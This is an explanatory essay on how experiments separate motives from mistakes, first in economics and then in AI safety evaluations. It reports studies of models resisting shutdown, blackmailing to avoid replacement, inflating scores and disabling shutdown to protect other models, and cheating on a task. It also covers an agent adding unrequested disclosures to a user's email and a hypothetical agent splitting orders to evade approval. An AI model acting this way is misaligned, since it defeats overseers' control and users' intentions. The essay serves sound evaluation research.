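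Experiments with computer partners also cast doubt on a popular way of sorting people into types. In many experiments, about half the players are "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, apparently out of fairness. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers. It also found that people who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to cooperate more. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, this study and an earlier one both classed about 50% of people as conditional cooperators even though nobody else benefited from their gifts. In the University of Oxford's *Giving money*, Burton-Chellew suggests that many of these people thought generosity would earn them money.

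### What the difference measures

Both designs build a control that keeps the difficulty of the task and removes the motive, then read the motive from the difference. It helps to write down what this difference contains. Let $D$ be how often people deviate from the incentive-optimal choice, and suppose that motives and mistakes simply add up:

$$D_{\text{real}} - D_{\text{control}} = (M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{control}}) + (E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{control}}),$$

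where $M$ is the part due to the motive and $E$ the part due to mistakes. The difference equals the motive only if the control removes all of the motive, so that $M_{\text{control}} = 0$, and leaves the mistakes unchanged, so that the $E$ terms cancel.

Neither design fully meets these conditions. Payment by rank added another rule to understand, which probably increased mistakes in the control and made kindness look smaller. The computer condition may have made the incentives more obvious, which would reduce mistakes in the control and make kindness look larger. Because these biases run in opposite directions, it is reassuring that both experiments estimated confusion at roughly half, though they used different units and different people.

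The controls may also not have removed the motive completely. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that people with computer partners may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues made players pass a quiz before starting, and only 2.5% to 4% then failed a question about how much to give to earn the most.

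Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of players in the second of Wang and colleagues' two studies passed the quiz but then failed a different question. The question was whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. It doesn't, because keeping everything always earns the most. Strømland and colleagues suggest that a player could answer the quiz correctly but still believe that giving would influence the others within the same round. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

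That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show that the remaining confusion is small. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, note that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with an ordinary quiz, so they couldn't show that their longer quiz reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also cite an earlier finding that people gave less to computers when the instructions called gifts "donations" instead of "investments". If people gave to computers mainly out of social habit, the word "donations" should probably have led them to give more. The finding makes more sense if "investments" led some of them to expect a profit.

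Still, people treat some machines socially. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, players cooperated with a computer about as often as with a person, but betrayed a roulette wheel 16% more often than a person. This is only a partial objection to Houser and Kurzban's design, because their players knew that the computer's moves were fixed, while the players in the laterSstudy knew nothing about how the computer worked. A roulette wheel may be the better control, because people don't expect it to learn or respond.

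Even an imperfect control can reveal a motive that a direct comparison with the theory would miss. Andreoni describes an earlier experiment in which the best selfish gift was in the middle of the range, so players could err by giving too much or too little. One of the two groups of players paid a tax that went into the public good. Neither group's gifts differed significantly from the selfish prediction, so either group alone would have shown no sign of kindness. But the two groups differed from each other in the way we would expect if players were kind.

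### Estimating altruism and noise together

Another way to separate motives from mistakes is to vary the cost of giving and its benefit to others independently. In Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), *Private costs and public benefits*, a player who kept a token earned 5 cents. A player who gave it away got back 2 or 4 cents, so giving cost 3 cents or 1 cent. Each of the other players in the group received between 2 and 12 cents, and groups had two or four members. Thirty-two students chose how many of 25 tokens to give in each of ten versions of the game. They got no feedback between versions, and a die roll determined which version they were paid for.

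A selfish player who makes mistakes should make fewer of them when they cost more, but has no reason to care how much the others receive. In groups of two where giving a token cost 1 cent, the average gift rose from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens when the amount the other player received for it rose from 2 to 12 cents, which noise alone can't explain. In groups of four where each other player received 6 cents per token, raising the cost from 1 to 3 cents also cut the average gift from 14.3 to 10.5 tokens.

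To estimate both influences at once, Goeree, Holt and Laury supposed that players value a cent for someone else at some fraction $\alpha$ of a cent for themselves. If giving a token costs $c$ and brings $m$ to each of the other $n-1$ players, its value to the giver is

$$s = \alpha(n-1)m - c,$$

and the chance of giving $x$ tokens is proportional to $e^{sx/\mu}$. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/μ. The best-fitting values were α = 0.10 and μ = 19 cents, which means that a typical player would give up at most 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar.

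In the group of four where giving a token costs 3 cents and brings each other player 2 cents, giving a token is worth 0.10 × 3 × 2 − 3 = −2.4 cents to the giver. A player who made no errors would give nothing, but with this much noise the model predicts an average gift of 6.4 tokens. The students gave an average of 4.9.

Noise accounts for much of the giving this model predicts. If we set α to zero and keep μ at 19, the predicted average over all ten versions falls only from about 10.6 tokens to 8.4. The actual average was 10.4. A selfish but careless player would therefore look rather generous, and an investigator who treated every gift as altruistic would greatly overestimate altruism.

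This test is more demanding than fitting the bonus for C to the supplier record, because two numbers had to fit ten averages. When a token brought 6 cents to one person, students gave 7.7 tokens on average, but when it brought 2 cents to each of three people, they gave 4.9. The model wrongly predicts 6.4 in both cases because it includes only the total benefit to others. Goeree, Holt and Laury fit the averages better with a nonlinear version in which the value of helping also depends on how much each side already has.

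Neither version can show that α measures kindness. A player who wrongly believed that a tenth of the others' earnings would come back as profit would have the same $s$ and make the same choices. To rule this out, the researchers would also need to run the ten versions with computers in place of the other players and check whether α falls to zero.

### Lotteries without the risk

Economists face the same problem when they study attitudes to risk. People often pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, to use an example from the blog Data Colada. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, explains such choices by how people feel about risk. But people might also make them because they are bad at working out what a lottery is worth.

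In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the risk. For each lottery, he built a "mirror" that replaced the probabilities with fixed shares of the prizes. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50. The participant has no risk to enjoy or fear, but still has to combine the same numbers.

If the usual anomalies came from attitudes to risk, they should have disappeared in the mirrors. Oprea found that they remained, often just as strong. The people who showed them in mirrors also tended to show them in lotteries. He concluded that much of the behavior that theories of risk try to explain comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complicated.

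Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the similarity between mirrors and lotteries to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that these people drove the similarity. The group chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Errors were also more common on the questions about mirrors than on those about lotteries, so the mirrors, which were meant to serve as a control, seem to have been harder to understand than the lotteries. Among participants who made no errors, the median value given to a mirror matched its true value.

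Confused answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, in which people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Suppose that some participants name a random amount between $0 and $25. On average they will say $12.50, which is far too much for 10% of $25 and far too little for 90% of it. Other participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and carried their real attitudes to risk over into the control.

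In his reply, Oprea dropped everyone who had made an error and found that the pattern persisted in the average valuations, though not in the medians. The correlation between people's mirror and lottery anomalies stayed about as strong. The two sides' figures are compatible. For example, if six people in ten correctly value a mirror at $2.50 and the other four value it at $6, the median is $2.50 but the average is $3.90.

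The comment seriously weakens the claim that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike, because most people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly. The reply supports the narrower claim that complexity leads some people to err in a consistent direction even after passing the comprehension questions. It is hard to say how much of ordinary behavior toward risk these errors explain. Dropping three-quarters of the participants leaves a group that is probably better at arithmetic than most people, and the disagreement is partly about people outside that group.

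### Letting people correct their choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let participants judge their own choices. They first gave people an incentive to report which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. The participants then chose among lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that the person had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the person reconsider.

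Many people endorsed the standard rules, broke some of them, and then changed their choices to comply. This suggests the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. Someone who sees the conflict and keeps the choice may have a real preference that the rule doesn't capture, or may not mind being inconsistent.

The company could ask its purchasing agent whether it should always buy from the cheapest supplier, then show it an order for C and let it revise. A revision would be weak evidence of a mistake, because language models often defer to a hint that something is wrong, and an agent hiding a preference for C would also have reason to comply. The company could check for deference by questioning some correct orders for A in the same way. If the agent revises those too, its revisions reveal little about why it chose C. If it revises only the orders for C, the company should still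 watch whether its later, unprompted orders change.

### A matched control for the purchasing agent

A matched control for the purchasing agent keeps the prices and the arithmetic but removes whatever could make C attractive. The simplest version replaces the supplier names with invented ones. It keeps the savings of 10, 9 and 6, the per-crate quote for the worst offer, the order forms and the shuffled lists.

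Suppose C gets 30% of real orders, while the same offer under an invented name gets 12%. C's name appears to account for the difference of 18 percentage points. With 1,000 orders in each condition, the standard error of this difference is about 1.8 points. With 30 orders in each, it is about 10 points, too large for the comparison to be much use.

The agent may also calculate more carefully in the control than it does on real orders, because a bare list of made-up suppliers may look like an arithmetic exercise. The company can borrow Andreoni's third condition and present the real names in the same bare list. If C's share there is 20%, the name accounts for at least the 8 points between that and the control's 12%. The 10 points between 20% and the 30% on real orders came from the change of format, which could have reduced either mistakes or the effect of C's name. So the name's effect is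 between 8 and 18 points, and the remaining 12% of orders have some other cause.

That other cause could still be an attraction to C. If C has the shortest order form, it keeps this advantage in the control, and the company would wrongly attribute the form's effect to difficulty. The agent might also recognize C from its product codes despite the new name. Each possible attraction therefore needs its own control.

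Swapping names avoids some of these problems. The company could put C's name on B's offer and B's name on C's, and leave the prices, forms and product codes unchanged. The agent would see the same three names and face the same arithmetic, so its mistakes should change less than they would with invented names. If it has been misreading crate prices, about 300 orders in 1,000 should stay with the offer quoted by the crate. If the bonus of 3.6 is attached to C's name, about 991 should go to the offer under that name, which now also brings a saving of 9. The agent could also favor the name because it has learned that C delivers on time, so the company should check what the agent believes about each supplier before concluding that favoring C is one of the agent's own goals.

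## Changing incentives and instructions to see what behavior follows

If the agent's orders follow C's name, the company still doesn't know what attracts the agent to C. To find out, it could keep prices the same and change whatever makes C useful for the suspected goal. This is a better test than making C more expensive to favor, because an agent with a goal and an agent that merely makes errors will both buy less from C as its offer gets worse.

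### Why raising the stakes is not enough

Take only the 600 orders for A and the 300 for C. Let Δ be the amount by which A's saving exceeds C's, which is currently 4. In the Boltzmann model with a bonus $w$ for C,

$$\ln \frac{P(C)}{P(A)} = \beta w - \beta\Delta.$$

Widening the gap by 1 lowers this quantity by β, whatever the size of the bonus, so C loses orders under either explanation.

A quick drop in orders doesn't show that the agent never cared about C, because an agent that prefers C can abandon it faster than an agent with no preference if it responds more precisely to payoffs. An agent with no preference and β ≈ 0.17 chooses A about twice as often as C, and so does an agent with β = 1.79 and a bonus of 3.6 for C. If A's saving rose from 10 to 11, the first agent would choose A about 2.4 times as often as C, while the second would choose A about 12 times as often as C.

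The company can learn more from the agent's choices when the two offers are equal. At Δ = 0, the careless agent should split its orders evenly, while the agent with the bonus would choose C about 650 times for each time it chose A. An uneven split can show that something besides the true savings affects the choice, but not whether the cause is a preference for C, C's place in the list or misread crate prices.

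Now suppose the company suspects that the agent favors C because C uses recycled packaging. In half of a set of test orders, the supplier information says that C has switched to ordinary packaging, and everything else stays the same. If the packaging earned C its bonus, $w$ falls to zero and C gets less than one order in 1,000. If the agent misreads crate prices, C keeps its 300. The price gap cancels when we subtract one condition from the other:

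$$(\beta w - \beta\Delta) - (0 - \beta\Delta) = \beta w.$$

This test checks a single suspected reason, unlike a matched control. The other half of the orders should carry an equally prominent but irrelevant notice about C, such as one about its new logo, in case any news about C changes how closely the agent reads C's offer.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to AI safety tests. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may care less about survival, or it may be less willing to interfere with any process people have set up. Both explanations fit the lower rate, but they predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. Comparing runs in which interference would change the outcome with runs in which it wouldn't gives direct evidence about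 self-preservation.

### Models that resist shutdown

A dispute over shutdown experiments shows how much the findings depend on which feature the experimenter changes. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 language models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism to complete the task.

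Resistance to shutdown varied greatly between models. It also depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared. The researchers were surprised that models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

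Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier version of Palisade's work. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro fetch math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut down the machine, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, so stopping to look around or save its work counted as a failure to comply. This measure was stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

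| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

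Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

The last two conditions are the most informative because they separate finishing the task from surviving. If the model had resisted in order to survive, it should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, but the threat made no difference. Resistance disappeared when the shutdown was moved to the end, where it still threatened survival but no longer interrupted the task. Both results suggest that the model resisted because the task was unfinished.

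The researchers tested the threat of wiping only alongside the clear priority instruction. Perfect compliance in that test shows that a model values following the instruction much more than surviving, but the model may still have a weaker wish to survive. Under less explicit instructions, warnings that a model would never run again have increased resistance. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could exist and argues that this environment is too noisy to measure it.

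The priority prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes responded to the warning by doing nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this clarification rather than the stated priority.

Gemini may not have believed the threat either. In runs without advance warning, 33% of its failures to comply included written reasoning that the shutdown might be part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but 89% of them included such reasoning. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may resist or accept shutdown for reasons that would not apply elsewhere.

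### Is resisting to finish a task less worrying?

One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what safety researchers fear. The worry rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. A model that doesn't value its own survival could still resist shutdown if it notices that it can't finish the task once it is off. The reader thinks the response to the clarified prompt shows that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to this reasoning. But developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance, and the reader expects such reasoning to grow stronger as models are trained on longer tasks.

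One investigator replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would block the task the model has just received. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thinks instruction-following and the narrow kind explain all the results, so the case adds no evidence for the general kind.

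The investigator seems right about what the experiment shows, and the reader is right that an agent with a narrow goal could still do harm. Suppose the purchasing agent blocks a manager who tries to stop it halfway through a batch of orders. The company would want to prevent this whatever the reason. But if the agent only wants to finish the batch, adding a sentence to its instructions saying that managers may interrupt it could be enough to prevent the blocking. An agent that values its own survival would have a reason to resist even after the batch was done, and perhaps to look for a way around that instruction.

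Another objection to the ambiguity explanation is that clear instructions sometimes fail. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, they failed in up to 97% of trials for some models. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than its own wording, which it takes as further evidence that models are very sensitive to instructions. That is a fair reading, but a developer who has written a clear instruction still can't know whether its wording will work. The clarified prompts were also tried on only three models, so the results can't show that ambiguity explains the behavior of GPT-5 or Grok 4.

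### Blackmail and prompts that emphasize the goal

The same question arose over tests in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The research found that this behavior came largely from prompts stressing how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, the risk that models would scheme or sabotage to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

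*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* instead added three lines to the system prompt in a scenario from Anthropic, in which an agent works for a simulated company. The lines told the agent to "use all available information, including personal information to achieve your goals". Blackmail rose from 18% to 68% of runs for the small open model Ministral 8B, and from 28% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B.

The post concludes that the capability was there all along and the default behavior hid it. That may be true, but the result is weaker evidence about motive. Telling an agent to use personal information comes close to suggesting blackmail, so the lines may have changed what the model thought its user wanted. The rates also shouldn't be taken as estimates for current frontier models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial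 progress on the original blackmail tests. They also advise caution about rates from scenarios that researchers found by searching for failures, because a model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version most likely to make it fail.

### Models that protect other models

Prompts that emphasize the goal can't explain every case. Kahn also reports on a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models to evaluate another AI model or manage the files that stored it. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, yet all seven sometimes did, for example by inflating the other model's scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance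 of the assigned task.

This shows that models can resist a shutdown without goal-emphasizing language, but it doesn't contradict the March research, which concerned models protecting themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when no other model was present, and in an average of 31% when it knew of another model. The history between the two models may have acted as a cue, much as goal-emphasizing language does in other tests.

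*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested whether loyalty to fellow AIs explains the behavior. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the working history the same. Across four models, the rates for humans and AIs did not differ significantly. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain this better than loyalty to AIs.

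The comparison could still have missed a moderate difference, because with 50 runs per condition, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The replication mostly confirmed that models protect trusted colleagues more, but Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with an unchanged setup, possibly because Google had updated it.

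Song's team doesn't know what causes the behavior. The possible causes it lists include role-playing, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. Replacing the AI with a person doesn't rule out any of them.

### Varying twelve features at once

Most of these experiments changed a few features of one scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features across 11 test environments and registered their main questions and methods in advance. They measured "unsanctioned" behavior, in which a model acts on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values caused the behavior, when other explanations often fit.

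In one environment, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, an email assistant can fail to send a message its user asked for. The 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, so they are less varied than 11 unrelated environments would be.

Half of the features are "strategic", meaning they affect whether unsanctioned behavior would make sense for an agent pursuing a goal, according to the theory of instrumental convergence.

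| Feature | Type | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people in the scenario have aims that conflict with the model's |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will apparently review the model's actions |
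| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its intended effect |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the prompt tells the model to avoid actions people wouldn't want |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the prompt encourages acting alone or consulting people |
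| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How the prompt tells the model to think |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
| Date | Non-strategic | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The label the model puts around its reasoning |

The study covered 628,653 runs from 23 models made by four developers. The most capable were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed. For each run, the software chose every feature's setting independently at random. Runs with and without a goal conflict therefore had the same mix of threats, dates and instructions on average, so a difference in behavior between them could be attributed to the conflict.

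Unsanctioned behavior was rare at first, so the researchers had to modify the environments until it appeared. This can lead to a mistake they call circular analysis. Suppose someone keeps adjusting a scenario that threatens a model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the other details were chosen to produce misbehavior with the threat present. To avoid this, the researchers tested each adjustment on randomly chosen settings and models.

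The precaution helps, but goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so more of the feedback used to make the adjustments would have come from runs with a conflict than from runs without one. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effect of features like goal conflict, though they don't consider it a major problem.

### How to read an odds ratio of 1.5

To estimate the effect of each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. If $p$ is the chance of unsanctioned behavior, the model is

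$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, $c_i$ is the effect of that setting, and $b$ is a baseline for each combination of model and environment. The regression is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each effect, narrows that range as the data come in, and reports an average with a 95% interval.

Changing a setting multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by a fixed amount called the odds ratio. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the effect of goal instructions and goal conflict at roughly 1.5, depending on the models' capability. When behavior is rare, this means that it becomes about one and a half times as common. At higher rates it means less:

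| Rate before | Rate after an odds ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93.1% |

The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. The three permissive lines in the blackmail test had odds ratios of about 10 for Ministral 8B and 4 for Gemma 3 12B, far above 1.5. Odds ratios multiply, so two features with ratios of 1.5 would together raise a 10% rate to 20% if neither changes the effect of the other. The regression assumes this, and a limited check for such interactions found no significant ones.

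When a model chooses between a permitted action and an unsanctioned one, this regression has the same form as the Boltzmann model, so each effect corresponds to $\beta w$, a preference multiplied by the precision with which the model acts on it. A larger odds ratio could come from a stronger preference or from less noise, so comparing odds ratios between models doesn't directly compare the strength of their preferences.

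### What the roughly equal split means

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained behavior, with most models between 30% and 70%. To calculate this share, the researchers fitted one regression with the strategic features, one with the non-strategic features, one with all 12 and one with none. Let $S$, $N$ and $T$ be how much the first three improved the fit compared with the last. The strategic share is

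$$\frac{S + (T - N)}{2T}.$$

This averages what the strategic features add when they go in first ($S$) and last ($T - N$). If $S$ is 60, $N$ is 50 and $T$ is 100, the share is 55%. The researchers left out six models with too little evidence for a useful estimate.

The strategic share depends on which features the researchers included. Suppose strategic features explain 50 units out of 100, and the anti-misalignment and independence instructions explain 40 of the other 50. Without those two instructions, the strategic share would be 50 out of 60, or 83% instead of 50%, even if every model behaved the same way. UK AISI makes the same point when it calls the split somewhat arbitrary.

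How much a feature explains also depends on how often and how forcefully it appears. Instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions appeared in only 15% of runs, and would probably have explained more if they had appeared in half. Several paragraphs of messages might establish a goal conflict, while the cues about efficacy were often subtle. Deciding which features count as strategic is also a judgment call. The researchers count a goal in the system prompt as strategic, but a model that simply follows its prompt would also respond to that goal.

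UK AISI's claim that strategic features explained roughly half of all changes in behavior is too strong, because the figure is a share of only the variation that the regression explained. In a separate check on a few combinations of model and environment, even a regression with extra features captured on average about half of the variation that the settings could explain. The 12 main features alone often captured much less.

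The effects of single features are easier to interpret, and the largest came from goal instructions, goal conflict, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions. Goal instructions and goal conflict changed behavior in the expected direction in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect, so these results probably don't come from one unusual model or environment.

### Capability and goal conflict

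The importance of strategic features showed no clear overall trend as models became more capable. This was true both when the researchers sorted the 23 models into four groups, mainly by how long a task each could complete, and when they ranked the models by a different index of capability.

Goal conflict was a partial exception, with larger effects in the more capable groups. But much of this effect came from the email environment, in which a user asks the assistant to argue against buying computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53% of its runs there. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it without a goal conflict. When they didn't send it, they often asked the user to confirm the request first, which is a sensible response to a tense situation even though it counted as unsanctioned.

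When Järviniemi and colleagues removed the four environments where the behavior was easiest to explain innocently, the effects of goal conflict and goal instructions shrank greatly in the two most capable groups, and behavior in those groups became less strategic overall. The evidence for growing sensitivity to goal conflict is therefore weak, and the evidence that this reflects growing misalignment is even weaker.

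Some models also suspected that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced or considered this suspicion in 30% of the runs that the researchers checked. Among the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict made this more likely, with an odds ratio of up to about 2. A feature of a scenario could therefore change behavior by making the scenario look artificial, but the data were too weak to show how large this effect was.

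### Responding to an incentive without holding the goal

Even a large and consistent response to a strategic feature doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own. In these experiments, the researchers chose one of eight goals, such as putting business results ahead of abstract principles, and wrote it into the system prompt or the surrounding messages. A model that pursues such a goal against its user's wishes may be prioritizing one instruction over another. That can still cause harm, but it is different from having a lasting aim that the model would bring to other tasks.

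A goal conflict may also make an unsanctioned action more noticeable, or suggest a story in which an AI is expected to rebel. Efficacy, or whether the action would work, is a better test of whether a model acts for the sake of an outcome, because an agent that wants the outcome has less reason to take an action that can't produce it. Efficacy had only small effects. The researchers take that as some evidence that models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences, but they add that the models may have missed the subtle cues about what would work.

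UK AISI nevertheless says the results support claims that earlier incidents were partly signs of "genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious and says the work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about scheming and misalignment, because the researchers had no explicit model of what the AI systems believed or what outcomes they sought.

If the agent stops buying from C when C gives up recycled packaging, packaging matters to its choice, but the purchasing company still doesn't know why. The agent may be following a line about sustainability in the company's prompt, or it may believe that recycled packaging reduces disposal costs, in which case it is still trying to save money. The company could remove the line and tell the agent that disposal costs are the same for either kind of packaging. If the agent still stops buying from C only when C's packaging changes, the company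 could give it an unrelated task, such as choosing delivery routes, in which a less wasteful option costs slightly more. An agent with a goal of reducing waste should tend to choose that option, while one that had merely learned to associate recycled packaging with good suppliers would have no reason to.

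## Investigating why a model took a particular bad action

The purchasing company had a thousand orders to compare, but investigators often start with much less, perhaps a single log in which an agent did something alarming. Suppose managers must approve any order above $5,000, and the log shows that the agent split a $9,000 order for C into two orders of $4,500. The agent may have done this to avoid approval or for an ordinary reason.

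Researchers use the terms "model forensics" and "model incrimination" for investigating why a model took a particular bad action. The protocol in *Model Incrimination* has two steps. The investigator first reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts, change the scenario, and rerun it to see which prediction holds.

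### From a log to a prediction

Suppose the agent's reasoning before the split order mentioned both the approval limit and the size of C's delivery van, which holds only half the crates. The company can restore the agent to the moment before it ordered and raise the approval limit to $20,000. If the agent split the order to avoid approval, it should now place one order. If it did so because of the van, it should still place two. If the company instead doubles the size of the van, an agent avoiding approval should still place two orders, and one working around the van should place one.

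One such test is rarely enough, because most alarming incidents probably have innocent causes. Suppose that one in 20 reflects misalignment, and that a test comes out positive for 50% of misaligned models and 5% of confused ones. Each positive result then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 50/5 = 10. After two positive results, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 10 \times 10 \approx 5.3,$$

which is a probability of about 84%. After only one, it is about 34%, so an investigator who stopped there would accuse the wrong model two times out of three. The multiplication also assumes that the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both depend on the model believing a fictional scenario, a model that sees through the fiction could spoil both at once.

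Changing only one thing at a time is also hard. In the number-guessing task, where Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by opening a file, the investigators presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5% of runs. But the model's reasoning showed that the casual version also led it to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Removing the assessment framing alone may therefore reduce cheating by more than the observed 20 points.

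### The funding email

The most detailed case in *Why did my model do that?* concerns an agent that disclosed its employer's secrets. The user asked Kimi K2.5 to make a Myanmar-based company's email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that 73% of the company's revenue came from a government agency that used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model departed from the user's task by adding a warning about this to the email.

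The investigators first replaced the surveillance material with harmless content, and the warnings stopped completely. They then used the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about its motive. The model might have been worried about the law, the investors, the company's reputation or the people under surveillance, or it might have thought its instructions called for disclosure. They separated these possible motives from conditions that might make the model more willing to act on a concern, such as being told in the prompt that people rarely checked the logs.

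| Change to the scenario | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| The company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| The investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| No mention of an automated, rarely checked workflow | 51% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several cues removed together | about 3% |

The ethical cue clearly mattered most. The smaller effects are less certain. If each figure comes from roughly 100 runs, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

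The effects of some causes became clear only after the investigators had removed others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only slightly, from 65% to 59%. Once they had removed the ethical and legal cues and the sign that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The odds also fell much more in the second case, by a factor of about 7.6 compared with 1.3, so the contrast isn't just an effect of using percentage points. An investigator who had changed each cue on its own would have concluded that the country hardly mattered.

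In another scenario, the product helped a government move people off land it wanted for infrastructure. Adding a general statement that this was lawful cut warnings from 62% to 33%, while citing specific laws cut them only to 46%. The investigators couldn't fully explain why the vaguer assurance had the larger effect.

The investigators also varied the email's recipient. The model warned the recipient in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering a purchase. The rate fell to 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. *Why did my model do that?* infers that the model was protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. When the investigators asked the model about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, it chose this explanation every time over holding the company to account.

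That reading is plausible, but the recipient affects more than who might lose money. Omitting the surveillance contract is misleading in an investment pitch but hardly so in an email to landlords. Sending a confidential legal review to a reporter is also more drastic than sending it to the board. The model may have been judging what belonged in each email. Its answers about the 70 runs don't settle this, because the investigators offered it only those two reasons and "other".

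### DeepSeek R1 and the previous instance

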